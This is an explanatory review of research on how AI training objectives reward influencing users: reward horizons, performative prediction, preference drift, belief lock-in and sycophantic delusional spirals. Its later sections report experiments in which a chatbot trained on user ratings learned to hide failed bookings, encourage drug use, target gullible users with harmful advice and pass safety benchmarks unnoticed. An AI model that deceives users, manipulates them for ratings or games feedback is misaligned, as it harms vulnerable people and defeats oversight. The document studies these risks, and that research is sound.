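The matches with training practice are approximate. They assume that the conversation reveals the user's state, that people in the same state change in the same way, and that training covers the states in which users will start. Where these assumptions fail, a reward model mixes the judgements of many people in many states. Carroll and colleagues regard this mixture as a kind of privileged reward that nobody deliberately chose, and expect it to create influence incentives too.

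### Shorter and longer horizons

Under real-time reward, converting Bob no longer yields a net gain in reward when the horizon is two steps, so a developer can remove some incentives to influence users by keeping the horizon short. The system cannot learn a form of influence that takes longer than the horizon to carry out, and a form that fits within the horizon may not have time to recover the reward lost in carrying it out.

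Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a fairly broad class of cases, a long enough horizon creates an incentive to influence the user. Their theorem covers a finite DR-MDP with two user states, no randomness, and an irreversible change from one user state to the other. If some policy earns a higher long-run average reward per step after the change than any policy can earn without it, real-time reward creates an influence incentive at every sufficiently long horizon.

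The proof works because the cost of making the change is fixed while the gain grows with each further step. If the change costs C points compared with inaction and then gains g points per step, it pays once the number of later steps exceeds C/g. For Bob, C is 110 and g is 90, so two later steps are enough. (The theorem does not strictly cover Bob, who can change back, but the arithmetic is the same.)

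Short horizons create their own incentives. In the clickbait example, a misleading headline earns a recommender more reward now but leaves the user disillusioned, which lowers later rewards. With a horizon of one step, the best policy shows clickbait. A recommender with a longer horizon that replans at every step shows ordinary news. But if the interaction has a fixed end, the best policy under real-time reward shows news until the last step and then clickbait, because no later reward counts. Dialogue objectives that stop counting reward at the end of a conversation also leave out later effects on the user.

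YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. Carroll and colleagues point out that a longer horizon could also reward encouraging addictive use, which takes time to establish. The incentive to influence users can rise and then fall as the horizon lengthens. In one constructed case, an uninfluenced user gives 1 point per step. Influencing the user gives −10 points in each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by one each step. Influence gives a higher total only at horizons from 6 to 15 steps.

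A developer can also lengthen the horizon without intending to. A method that scores single replies has a long horizon if the score predicts a distant outcome. In 2016, for example, YouTube's recommender chose each video by the watch time it predicted for the whole session. Carroll and colleagues show that repeatedly deploying and retraining such a system should lead to the best long-horizon policy if its predictions are accurate and user behaviour is stable. Real users are probably not that stable, so retraining pushes the system toward that policy but is not guaranteed to reach it.

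### When a new training method exposes an incentive

An objective may contain an influence incentive even if training fails to find a policy that acts on it. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied when training finds such policies. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in the data it later receives. A news recommender might change who uses it by driving away moderate readers, or make the remaining readers more interested in the stories it shows. Such shifts can be good, as when a collision alarm prevents collisions. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden if the learner behaves as though it were absent, and they showed that changing the training method can reveal it. Later experiments with simulated users produced language models that acted on influence incentives.

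In one of two very simple environments called unit tests, a program predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so its best guess for both is zero. But guessing more than 0.5 for one of them makes the other easier to predict in the next round. A program that does this fails the test, because it has made its task easier instead of predicting better.

In the other test, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more than cooperating in the present round but lowers the next round's reward by one point. The discount factor is 0, so the agent should consider only the present round and defect. An agent that mostly cooperates fails the test because it gives up present reward to improve its future conditions, which the designers meant to rule out.

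Programs trained with ordinary gradient-based methods passed both tests. They often failed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which runs several programs side by side and periodically replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best. Larger populations and more frequent replacement made failure more common. The agent also failed when an outer learning process adjusted it to maximise its total reward over several rounds.

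Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action, failed in three of five runs without any outer process, cooperating about 80% to 90% of the time in those runs. Because the agent usually repeated its last move, it mostly cooperated in rounds that followed cooperation, when either move earned more. This inflated its estimate of the value of cooperating. A discount factor of 0 therefore does not guarantee that an agent will ignore the future.

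Krueger and colleagues' findings suggest that a company could select for long-term influence by choosing between versions of a chatbot after weeks of live testing, even if it trained every version on single replies. They did not study companies that do this.

The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves learners between copies of the environment, so that when a learner improves its future conditions, another learner gets the benefit. The equivalent for a chatbot would be to move users between versions during the test. In the unit tests, context swapping reduced failures almost to the level of ordinary training, although agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time with ten learners and replacement at every step.

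It did not work well in a simulated news recommender, where showing a story always increased readers' interest in its topic. Population-based training there made the recommender accurate sooner and readers' interests drift further. The extra drift appeared only in recommenders with accuracy above 60%, which suggests that a learner must be fairly capable before it can exploit such an incentive.

### Removing the reward that flows through the user

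Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, change the objective so that influencing the user earns no reward. They divide the state into an ordinary part and a delicate part, such as a person's political beliefs. A state is delicate if designers cannot easily specify a reward for it and deliberate action can easily harm it. If a path in their causal diagram leads from the system's action through the delicate state to the reward, the system can gain by controlling that state. A path-specific objective counts only the reward that arrives by other paths.

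To score an action a, designers replace the delicate state with the one that would have followed from a default action ā. The score is U(a, Z_ā), where U is the total reward and Z_ā is the delicate state under ā. The rest of the world responds to a as usual.

In their illustration, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 point and a short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path. The agent can push the person into a river. Under the ordinary objective, the best policy is to push the person. Under the path-specific objective, designers calculate rewards as if the person were still on the path, so pushing gains nothing and the agent takes the long path. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short path, because it still responds to what has actually happened.

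In Marta's case, a path-specific objective would score the chatbot's reply as if the reply had not changed her opinion of her sister. The chatbot could then no longer get higher ratings later in the conversation by hardening that opinion.

To apply this, designers need a causal graph that separates the delicate state from everything else, at least partial observations of that state, and a moral judgement about what belongs in it. They also have to estimate what the state would have been under the default action. Experiments alone cannot provide this estimate beyond a single step, because the same person would have to receive one reply while having the state of mind that a different reply would have produced.

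Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to estimate it. Designers can simulate a trusted default policy, apply a rule for how the state usually changes, or freeze the state at its present value. Freezing the state resembles initial reward and has the same risk of lock-in. Simulating a trusted policy requires a simulator that predicts how Marta's opinions would develop without the chatbot's influence, which simulators built from recorded conversations do not show.

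Even with perfect estimates, the method makes a system safe only if its unintended effects on the delicate state are harmless, a condition that Farquhar and colleagues call stability. They tested the method in the simulated news recommender, where this condition does not hold. Path-specific training slowed but did not stop the drift in readers' interests, with little loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they showed readers the same topics more often. Context swapping slowed the drift at first but led to more drift by the end.

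The method would not protect Derek either. The best policy still turns him into an unhappy poet when the calculation holds his ambition fixed. Carroll and colleagues count this as an influence incentive because every best policy changes him. Farquhar and colleagues would call it a side effect because the reward does not depend on the change in what he wants. A claim that a training method "removes the incentive to influence users" could be based on either definition, but only Carroll and colleagues' definition implies that some best policy leaves users as they would have been.

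### When influence is wanted

People often want a system to influence them. A tutor who leaves a student's beliefs unchanged has failed, and people go to therapy to change. Carroll and colleagues discuss this objection using an example in which an AI personal trainer decides whether to nudge Diana to exercise while she is lying on the couch, tired. When tired, she rates being nudged at −100 and not being nudged at +10. Once energised, she rates being nudged at +100 and not being nudged at −100.

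These numbers are identical to Bob's. Someone might reasonably want the system to leave Bob alone and nudge Diana, but a rule that uses only the states, actions and scores cannot distinguish the two cases. The difference must come from information that the model leaves out. For instance, Diana may have signed up for a personal trainer because she wanted nudges when she was tired. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot directly express such preferences about how one's own preferences should change, and suggest adding them.

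A proposed interim criterion avoids having to decide which version of a person is right. It counts a policy π as unambiguously desirable if EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every state θ the user could reach, where EU_θ is the expected total score by the standards of θ. The comparison is made separately for each state, so scores from different states don't have to be put on one scale. Inaction always meets this criterion, so a stricter version, ParetoUD, also requires that no other qualifying policy be better by the standards of one state and at least as good by the standards of the rest.

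This criterion permits some persuasion. For example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher would disagree about which career is better, but both agree with the present Taylor that staying undecided is worst, so the system may encourage either career. The criterion would also permit teaching a student a subject if the student would rather have learned it than not, both before and after learning it.

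The drawback is that a user's objection in a single state can block a policy. Diana's trainer has to leave her on the couch because she objects when she is tired. A therapist's plan would fail if the patient now rated it below doing nothing, however grateful the patient might be later. ParetoUD recommends inaction in four of the five examples for which Carroll and colleagues list the best policies, counting ordinary news as inaction for the recommender.

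The criterion also rejects behavior that scores below inaction for a version of the user that only manipulation could produce. Natural Bob might welcome help with checking sources, but the criterion would reject that help if the conspiracy theorist he could become scored it below inaction. When only inaction qualifies, Carroll and colleagues suggest that developers reconsider whether to build the system.

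Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that a criterion which so often recommends inaction has little practical use. They regard influence on preferences as natural and unavoidable, and propose to limit it. They divide the user state into momentary wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and values. The system pursues its best estimate of the user's well-being, but it must not create too much conflict between these layers, leave the user with too much regret about the whole course of events, or shift the user's preferences and beliefs beyond a limit.

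These constraints could allow the trainer to nudge Diana if exercise fits her longer-term commitments. But the test of regret, like final reward, uses the user's final state, so Bob the conspiracy theorist would pass it as easily as an energised Diana. Protecting Bob therefore depends mainly on the limit on how far the system may change him, which somebody has to set. Kanwal and Tran offer several ways to measure conflict between layers and describe their equations as a starting point for further work.

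*Moral Change or Noise? (2025)* proposes judging a change in someone's moral preferences by its cause. A system should follow the change if the person has thought the matter through with all the information, and may ignore it if it is only noise. This would help to distinguish Bob from a student, but a thumbs-up does not record why someone's opinion changed. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, a forum post, calls the problem unsolved because it is hard to find a principled difference between counselling people and manipulating them when both can change their goals.

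The comparison with inaction becomes harder when people also influence one another. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms (2026)* extends the analysis from one user to a population and examines how closely systems should follow people's values when social norms are changing. If Marta's friends also use chatbots, their advice no longer shows what she would have heard without chatbots.

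## Mathematical models of the loop over many rounds

Users can change even when no training objective rewards changing them. If a developer repeatedly releases a model, collects reactions and retrains, many small steps may produce a very different model and very different users. To study this, researchers write down a rule for how the model and users change in one round, apply it repeatedly, and work out where the process ends.

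### When deployment changes the data

The most general version comes from Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*. Ordinary machine learning assumes that data come from a fixed distribution. A prediction is performative if making it changes the outcome, as when a traffic app reports a clear road and drivers fill it. Perdomo and colleagues therefore give every model m its own distribution D(m), the data that people generate once the developer has deployed m. If L(m, D) is the average error of model m on data D, two kinds of solution are possible:

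- Model m is stable if L(m, D(m)) ≤ L(m′, D(m)) for every other model m′. No other model does better on the data that m produces, so retraining on those data gives m back.
- Model m is optimal if L(m, D(m)) ≤ L(m′, D(m′)) for every m′. Here each rival is judged on the data that it would produce itself.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. The same arithmetic applies to a chatbot that predicts which users will like jokes. Suppose that 70% of one group and 30% of another would like jokes if the predictions had no influence. The chatbot tells more jokes to users with high predictions, which makes them more likely to enjoy jokes. In the first group, the share who like jokes rises by 2 points for each 10 points by which the prediction exceeds 50%. In the second group, it falls by 2 points for each 10 points by which the prediction is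 below 50%.

A model trained on the original data predicts that 70% of the first group like jokes, and deploying it raises the true share to 74%. Retraining raises the prediction to 74% and the true share to 74.8%. With further retraining, both converge to 75%, the stable point. The optimal model predicts 83%, although only 77% like jokes once it is deployed. Its exaggerated predictions make users' reactions more extreme and so easier to predict, which lowers the average squared error from 0.188 at the stable point to 0.183.

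Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, call these two ways of reducing error learning and steering. Learning fits the model to people as they are now, and steering moves people to where the error is smaller. Repeated retraining involves only learning, because it never compares the data that different models would produce. Even so, a stable point is not necessarily good for users. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner liken stable points to echo chambers, since the data a stable model produces contain nothing to contradict it.

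Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if a number ρ is below 1. ρ is the largest shift in the data per unit of change in the model, times the largest change in the training gradient per unit of shift in the data, divided by the curvature of the loss (how steeply the error rises as the model moves away from its best setting). Each round multiplies the distance to the stable point by ρ or less. In the joke example, the distance shrinks to a fifth each round, from 5 points to 1 and then to 0.2.

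This result assumes that people respond weakly and gradually. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) points out that decisions based on a cutoff violate this assumption. If a school gives extra help to every student whose predicted chance of graduating is below some level, a tiny change in the prediction can cause a jump in the outcome. In the simplest case, the outcome is 1 if the prediction is at most one half and 0 if it is higher. No stable model exists in this case, and a developer who first predicts 0 will observe 1, retrain to predict 1, observe 0, and alternate between the two forever.

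Farina and Perdomo avoid the problem by letting the developer choose at random among several models. Such a mixture is stable if no single model would have had a lower average error on the data that the mixture produced. A no-regret algorithm has an average error that approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. They prove that any such algorithm generates an approximately stable mixture, no matter how people respond. In the cutoff example, retraining on all past data instead of only the latest round is a no-regret algorithm. It produces the predictions 0, 1, 0.50, 0.67, 0.50, 0.60 and so on, which approach one half.

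*Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), by the same two researchers, calls the earlier restrictions on a model's influence "patently false in practice". It reduces the number of releases needed for a stable mixture to roughly the number of model parameters times the logarithm of the desired precision. This helps with small models, but a language model has billions of parameters, and a platform might release a few dozen versions a year. The method also requires a convex (bowl-shaped) loss, which large neural networks do not have. It therefore does not guarantee that a repeatedly retrained chatbot will stabilize.

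The basic framework also assumes that deploying the same model twice produces the same data. This excludes a user like Marta, whose reaction to a reply depends on months of earlier conversations. Farina and Perdomo extend their result to data that depend on the whole history of releases. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies stability for policies that change their own environment.

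### What retraining recovers when influence is strong

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, drops the requirement that influence be weak and assumes instead that part of the outcome does not depend on the model. In his example, a platform predicts how long people will watch a video. Watch time is α × quality + κ × predicted watch time, because the platform displays videos with high predictions more prominently. Each round of retraining, with a penalty δ on large predictions, gives

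new prediction = (α · quality + κ · old prediction) / (1 + δ)

The predictions converge from any starting point when κ lies between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ, and the final prediction is α · quality / (1 + δ − κ). Suppose quality contributes 10% (α = 0.1), the display contributes 90% (κ = 0.9), and there is no penalty (δ = 0). Each round then removes a tenth of the remaining error, so about a tenth of the original error is left after 22 rounds, and the prediction eventually equals quality. With κ = 2 and no penalty, predictions grow without limit. Adding a penalty of δ = 4 makes them converge to a third of α · quality, so the developer recovers the order of the videos by quality, but not the true watch times.

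The predictions are guaranteed to rank items correctly only if the feedback is equally strong for every item. Hardt also gives a formula for unequal feedback, under which the ranking can be wrong. With α = 0.1 and no penalty, a video of quality 1 with feedback of 0.9 ends with a prediction of 1.0, while a video of quality 2 with feedback of 0.5 ends with 0.4. A penalty of 1 restores the right order in this case. If flattery increases demand for itself more than candour does, retraining could similarly favour flattery among users who initially preferred candour.

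For language models, Hardt considers a developer who trains each version on a mixture of fresh human text and text written by the previous version. If η is the share written by the model, P* the distribution of human text and Pₜ the distribution of the model's text in round t, then

Pₜ₊₁ = (1 − η) · P* + η · Pₜ

The gap between the model and human text is multiplied by η each round. Even with 10% fresh text, it halves about every seven rounds. If the developer instead keeps all earlier text in a growing pool and adds to it in the same proportions, the gap shrinks much more slowly, and each halving takes about a thousand times as many rounds as the one before. With no fresh text, the model does not change.

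These results assume unlimited data and a perfect fit in every round, so they leave out the gradual loss of rare material that other researchers have found when models train on samples of their own output. They also assume that fresh text always has the same distribution, which would fail if people began to write like the chatbots they use. Finally, the model doesn't include any selection between outputs, whereas a developer who trains on thumbs-up ratings uses the replies people preferred.

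### When preferences follow the output

Selection by users and change in users both enter the model of Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*. In each round, users see K outputs at a time and pick one, and the developer trains the next version on the picks. Each type of output x has a list of features φ(x), and users have a matching list of preference weights w. The reward of x is the sum of its features multiplied by their weights. Users pick x with probability proportional to e^(τ · reward), where the sharpness τ sets how consistently they pick the option they prefer. Two equations then describe a round:

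pₜ₊₁(x) = (1 − η) · q(x) + η · pₜ(x) · Hₜ(x)

wₜ₊₁ = (1 − d) · wₜ + d · Σₓ pₜ₊₁(x) · φ(x)

In the first, pₜ(x) is the share of the model's output that is of type x, and Hₜ(x) is how many times more common x is among users' picks than in that output. The distribution q describes outside data, and η is again the share of training data that comes from the model. The second equation moves users' preferences towards the average features of the new output, at a drift rate d. (If the weights grow too large, a further step scales them back.)

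In a simple example, two items, A and B, have no features in common. A starts with 60% of the output and a preference weight of 0.6, and B starts with 40% and a weight of 0.4. Users pick one output from each pair, τ is 1, d is 0.5, and the developer uses no outside data. In the first round, 36% of pairs contain only A and 48% contain both items. Users pick A from a mixed pair with probability 1/(1 + e^(−0.2)), or about 0.55. A's share of the picks is therefore 0.36 + 0.48 × 0.55, or about 0.62, and this becomes its share of the next version's output. Users' weight for A then moves halfway from 0.60 towards that share.

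| | A's share of output | Users' weight for A | Chance of picking A over B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.550 |
| After round 1 | 0.624 | 0.612 | 0.556 |
| After round 2 | 0.650 | 0.631 | 0.565 |

A's share rises whenever users favour A, and users keep favouring A because its share stays above one half. The share passes 95% in the eleventh round and approaches 100%. If users' weights had stayed at 0.6 and 0.4, A would still have taken over, but in about 25 rounds. Repeated selection therefore causes the collapse, and the drift in preferences speeds it up.

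Drift can also change which item dominates. Suppose users begin with a slight preference for A, at 0.55 to 0.45, but the model's output is 70% B. With fixed preferences, A eventually dominates. With a drift rate of 0.5, one round lowers the weight for A to 0.43, and B gains from then on. A developer who saw only the final ratings would find that users strongly prefer what the model produces, but would not know that they initially preferred A.

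Wei and colleagues prove that, without outside data, any item can be an end state in which it is all the model produces and all users want. They also prove that the system converges to such a state if it starts close enough to it and no other item has the same features. A start of 60% is too far away for this guarantee to apply, but the two-item case is simple enough to solve directly.

They tested the model with an image generator and simulated users. In each of 20 rounds, the generator produced 10,000 images, and the researchers selected 5,000 using a formula for users' preferences and trained the generator on them. When the simulated users initially preferred aeroplanes, aeroplanes rose from about 10% of images to more than 95%. When they preferred cats, the output moved towards cats. But the drift rate was only 0.01, so preferences could move less than a fifth of the way towards the output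 in 20 rounds. These runs mainly show that selection can make a real generator collapse, and provide little evidence about how people's tastes respond.

Outside data can prevent the collapse. Wei and colleagues prove that if the share η of training data made by the model is small enough, the system converges to a single equilibrium from any starting point. Their condition is η(L₁ + 2L₂) < 1, where L₁ = 2e^(2τ)(2 + e^(2τ)) bounds how strongly a change in the output can affect the next round's picks, and L₂ = 2τe^(4τ) does the same for a change in preferences. At a sharpness of τ = 1, this condition holds only if at least 99.7% of the training data comes from outside.

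That requirement is far stricter than necessary because it allows for the worst possible case. The image generator stayed close to an even mixture of classes with 90% outside data, although the formula would allow only about one model-made image in ten billion at that sharpness. In the two-item example, if the outside data contain A and B equally, the exact minimum needed to return the output to an even split is 20% outside data. With only 10%, A settles at about 87%. In Hardt's language-model equation, a constant 10% of fresh text is enough to bring the model all the way back to human text. The two-item example needs more because users' choices push the output away from the outside data in every round.

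The outside data can be chosen to suit a goal instead of sampled at random. In another experiment, Wei and colleagues wanted to keep each of four costly image classes above 8% of the output. A mixture of outside images chosen for this goal achieved it at about two thirds of the cost of a uniform mixture that also succeeded.

The models' prediction of lock-in depends on users being drawn towards whatever they see most. Users who got bored with what they saw most would move away from it, and those who formed their tastes mainly through friends, books or work would not move much. The remedy depends on the outside data staying fixed. If developers collected that data from people whose tastes had already followed the model, the data would pull the system back less and less.

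### Evidence that returns as confirmation

Feedback can also distort beliefs about facts. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) models one AI system and N − 1 people, all trying to estimate the same unknown number. Each takes an independent, noisy measurement every round. The AI also learns what the people believe and tells them its combined estimate, which they combine with their own evidence. The people do not talk to one another.

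Two trust parameters set the weight given to these reports. The AI multiplies each person's stated confidence by λ₁, and each person multiplies the AI's stated confidence by λ₂. Confidence here means precision, the reciprocal of the variance, and precisions add when independent evidence is combined. A trust value of 1 means treating a report as equal to one's own evidence, and 0 means ignoring it.

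People mistakenly treat the AI's estimate as independent evidence when it already contains their own earlier beliefs. Suppose there are 100 people and one AI, so N = 101, and both trust parameters are 0.1. If each person reports one unit of confidence, the AI counts a tenth of each and adds 10 units to its own. When it reports back, each person counts a tenth of those 10 units and gains one unit of apparent confirmation, which is as much confidence as they first reported, although no one has learned anything new.

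Each round trip multiplies confidence by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂, which is exactly 1 in this example. If both trust parameters were 0.11, this factor would be 1.21, and one unit of confidence would grow to almost seven after ten round trips. Each person gains only one new measurement per round, so the repeatedly amplified early beliefs eventually leave new measurements with almost no weight. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group's beliefs converge to the true value with probability 1 when the factor is 1 or less, and with probability zero when it is above 1.

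Numerical runs showed the same change. With a factor of 0.9, the group's belief approached the truth. At 1.0 it still tended towards the truth but became overconfident, and at 1.1 it settled on a wrong value in all 15 runs.

"Wrong" here means anything other than the exact value. The theorem does not give the size of the error, and if 100 people's early measurements had independent errors, their average could be quite accurate. The more worrying result is that the group becomes ever more certain and can no longer correct its error, whatever its size.

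The trust threshold is as low as 0.1 because, in the model, the AI's confidence increases with every person it learns from. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to give each opinion less weight in a larger group. If the AI averaged people's reports, giving each a weight of 1/(N − 1), the factor would equal λ₂ for a group of any size. Lock-in would then require people to trust the AI more than their own evidence.

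More independent measurements at the same steady rate would not break the lock-in, since the model already includes them. People could avoid it by subtracting their own contribution from what the AI tells them, but they would need to know what the AI had learned from whom. A lasting fall in trust would also break the lock-in if it brought the factor below 1, because the echo would then fade exponentially and the accumulated measurements would regain their influence. Qiu and colleagues name fact-checking and AI abilities that do not come from human data as other forces against lock-in, but leave open how strong they are.

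To study beliefs expressed in words, they also simulated 100 people with the language model GPT-4.1-Nano. Each simulated person held an opinion on one of four topics from an online debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. The same language model played an authority that saw the group's opinions and gave advice. The simulated people consulted the authority and updated their opinions for 200 rounds, and another model placed each opinion on a scale from 0 to 1. On all four topics, the group converged near 0.1 or 0.9.

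The instructions probably contributed to this. They described the authority as an expert, limited opinions to fewer than ten words, and required the agents to take an unambiguous stance instead of calling the issue complex. The agents also received no new evidence during the simulation. The simulation shows that language models given these roles can converge on an extreme view, but it supports the theorem less strongly than the numerical runs do. Qiu and colleagues also looked for falling diversity in records of real chats.

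### A rational user and a sycophantic chatbot

A group and repeated retraining are not necessary for a false belief to reinforce itself. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, model a single conversation with a fixed chatbot. The user wonders whether vaccines are safe or dangerous and initially gives each a probability of 50%. In the model, they are safe. Each round has four steps:

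1. The user states one of the two opinions, with a probability equal to her current belief in it.
2. The chatbot privately obtains two facts, each of which has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth.
3. The chatbot reports on one of them. With probability 1 − π, it picks a fact at random and reports it truthfully. With probability π, it makes whichever claim best supports the opinion she has just stated, even if it has to invent the claim.
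4. The user updates her belief with Bayes' rule.

A naive user in this model reasons perfectly but assumes that every reply is a randomly chosen true fact. A reply that points to danger therefore multiplies her odds that vaccines are dangerous by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. If she first says that they are dangerous and the chatbot supports her, her belief rises to 60%, which makes her more likely to say so again. After three such replies it is 77%. She becomes more than 99% sure once the replies pointing to danger outnumber those pointing to safety by 12.

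Chandra and colleagues call it a catastrophic spiral when a user reaches this level of certainty in the false opinion within 100 rounds. They simulated 10,000 conversations at each of 11 values of π. With an impartial chatbot, fewer than 1% of users spiralled, because the facts they heard happened to favour the false opinion. The rate was significantly higher at π = 0.1 and reached 50% at π = 1, when the replies contain no information about vaccines. A chatbot that invented claims at random, without regard to the user's opinion, caused fewer spirals at every value of π above zero. Adapting replies to what the user has just said therefore adds to the harm done by the false claims themselves.

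Records of real conversations provide some evidence that chatbots and users influence each other. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) reports that a statistical model of delusional chats fits significantly better when it includes influence in both directions.

Restricting the chatbot to true facts reduces the number of spirals but does not eliminate them, because the chatbot can still choose which fact to report. If the user says that vaccines are dangerous, at least one of the two facts points to danger 64% of the time, compared with 40% for a fact chosen at random. With a fully sycophantic but truthful chatbot, once a naive user is more than about 71% confident that vaccines are dangerous, the replies push her further towards that false belief on average. Three more replies pointing to danger than to safety are enough to take her past this tipping point.

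An informed user knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and estimates how sycophantic it is while learning about vaccines. This lowers the rate of spirals at every value of π. When π is high, she notices that the replies keep agreeing with her and discounts them, so her belief stays near 50%. She avoids a confident mistake but learns very little. Moderate sycophancy is harder to detect, and for π from 0.1 to 0.5 the rate of spirals remains significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot.

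Chandra and colleagues compare this to a result in economics, in which a prosecutor who chooses what evidence to gather can obtain more convictions even from a judge who fully understands the strategy. The remaining risk is small. Bayes' rule implies that a user whose assumptions about the chatbot are correct can become 99% sure of the false opinion in at most about 1% of conversations, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she thought possible. The very high rates in the simulations therefore come from the naive user's mistaken trust. But even an increase of a tenth of a percentage point would affect a million people among a billion users.

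When the two remedies are combined, a truthful chatbot unexpectedly causes more spirals among informed users than one that invents claims. The rate is significantly above the impartial level when π is 0.2 or higher. Chandra and colleagues suggest that selective truths leave fewer statistical traces for the user to detect. In the model, a chatbot that always reported both facts would remove the problem because it could not choose between them.

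These results also assume that the user hears about vaccines only from the chatbot. If a naive user is already convinced that vaccines are dangerous and the chatbot is truthful but fully sycophantic, she needs about 1.5 independent facts from elsewhere per chatbot reply before the evidence favours the truth on average. If the chatbot invents claims freely, she needs more than five per reply. One conversation with a doctor might count for many such facts, but only if she trusts the doctor at least as much as the chatbot.

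## Training experiments with simulated users

Theory can show that a training objective rewards manipulating users, but not that training would produce a manipulative chatbot. Testing this on people would be expensive and could harm them, so researchers simulate users with language models. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a chatbot trained repeatedly on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The chatbot learned to encourage drug use and to lie about failed bookings. When only some users rewarded harmful advice, it learned to give such advice mainly to them.

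### Four settings and what the chatbot learned

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Each round of training had four steps:

1. The chatbot talks with simulated users, starting from situations that another language model has written.
2. A language model playing the user rates each reply from 1 to 10.
3. The researchers label the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations "thumbs up" and the lowest-rated sixteenth "thumbs down", and discard the rest.
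4. Training makes replies from the first group more likely and replies from the second less likely. The new version then starts the next round.

Every round used on-policy data, as a company would if it released each version and collected ratings. The training method, Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, needs only single replies marked good or bad, like real thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The researchers prepared about 128,000 starting situations and never repeated one within a run, so the chatbot could not succeed by memorising them.

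| Setting | Situation | What earns a high rating | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A user wants to give in to a harmful habit | Encouragement | To encourage drug use, theft and violence, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking | The booking tool fails, and the user cannot see the error | Hiding the error | To claim success, talk the user out of the booking, or carry on as if nothing had happened |
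| Advice on actions | A user is unsure whether to do something harmful | The user does it, enjoys it and rates later replies higher | To leave out the risks and encourage the action |
| Politics | A user asks a question that reveals a political opinion | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Before this training, the chatbot almost always behaved well, except in some of the conversations about actions. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. In one therapy conversation, a chef who had promised his wife after an overdose that he would stay off heroin asked about taking some before a food critic's visit. The trained chatbot called it a great idea. In another setting, it told a transplant patient that missing one dose of anti-rejection medicine would probably make little difference.

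Only the advice setting closely resembles the influence incentives in the formal models, because in that setting a reply changes what the user does and so how the user rates the next reply. In the other settings, the chatbot exploits users' fixed standards for rating replies. Williams and colleagues therefore call the behaviour "feedback gaming" and reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes in a person. The simulated users also learned nothing from one round to the next, so the experiment leaves out how months of use change users, which is half of the feedback loop.

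The study also provides little evidence about long horizons. The researchers tried training over up to ten steps, but this was unstable and produced no more harm than training over one or two. They attribute this to a weak training method and expect manipulation to become more effective as methods improve.

### Singling out vulnerable users

The researchers doubted that every user would reward harmful encouragement, so they made most of the simulated users in the therapy-talk experiments unresponsive to it. They also gave the chatbot notes about each user, like those a memory feature stores. The notes described vulnerable users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

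Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to harm them and to treat the rest appropriately. The researchers gave one trained model two almost identical cases in which Mateo, a chef, had shouted at his assistant and then at his wife. In the case that described Mateo as independent, the chatbot offered to help him explore the causes of his anger. In the case that described him as gullible, it told him that his staff and family were weak and that his wife should be more submissive.

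According to the researchers' online summary, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs*, the share of vulnerable users had almost no effect on how often the chatbot harmed them. The summary suggests that the number of examples matters more than their share, just as a language model can learn about Paris even if less than 5% of its training data is about Paris. If so, a product with 100 million users could supply plenty of examples even if only one in a thousand were vulnerable.

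The chatbot could learn to target vulnerable users even without notes about their gullibility. In follow-up tests with equal numbers of both kinds of user, one version used notes that differed only in that vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned to target red-lovers faster than it had learned to target gullible users. In another version, there were no notes and the users' opening messages differed only slightly. The chatbot struggled to tell users apart in one-turn conversations but did so easily in two-turn conversations, because the user's second message gave it more evidence.

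The chatbot targeted vulnerable users less accurately when both kinds of user began with identical messages. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of conversations with the others, so about four in five of its harmful conversations were with vulnerable users. If it behaved the same way in a population with 2% vulnerable users, that share would fall to about 7%. The other harmful conversations would be with people who give such replies low ratings, so further training would probably make the chatbot more cautious. Being rare can therefore protect vulnerable users if the chatbot cannot recognise them, but a memory feature makes them easier to recognise.

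### Why tests and remedies failed

Standard safety tests barely detected these changes. One benchmark measures how much a user's stated opinion shifts a model's accuracy on quiz questions. The average shift was 0.14 before training and 0.13 after training in the therapy setting with 2% of users vulnerable. When every user was vulnerable, it rose only to 0.21. In a toxicity test, the model completes each of 400 sentences 25 times. The share of sentences with at least one toxic completion fell from 12% to 10% after the training with 2% vulnerable users.

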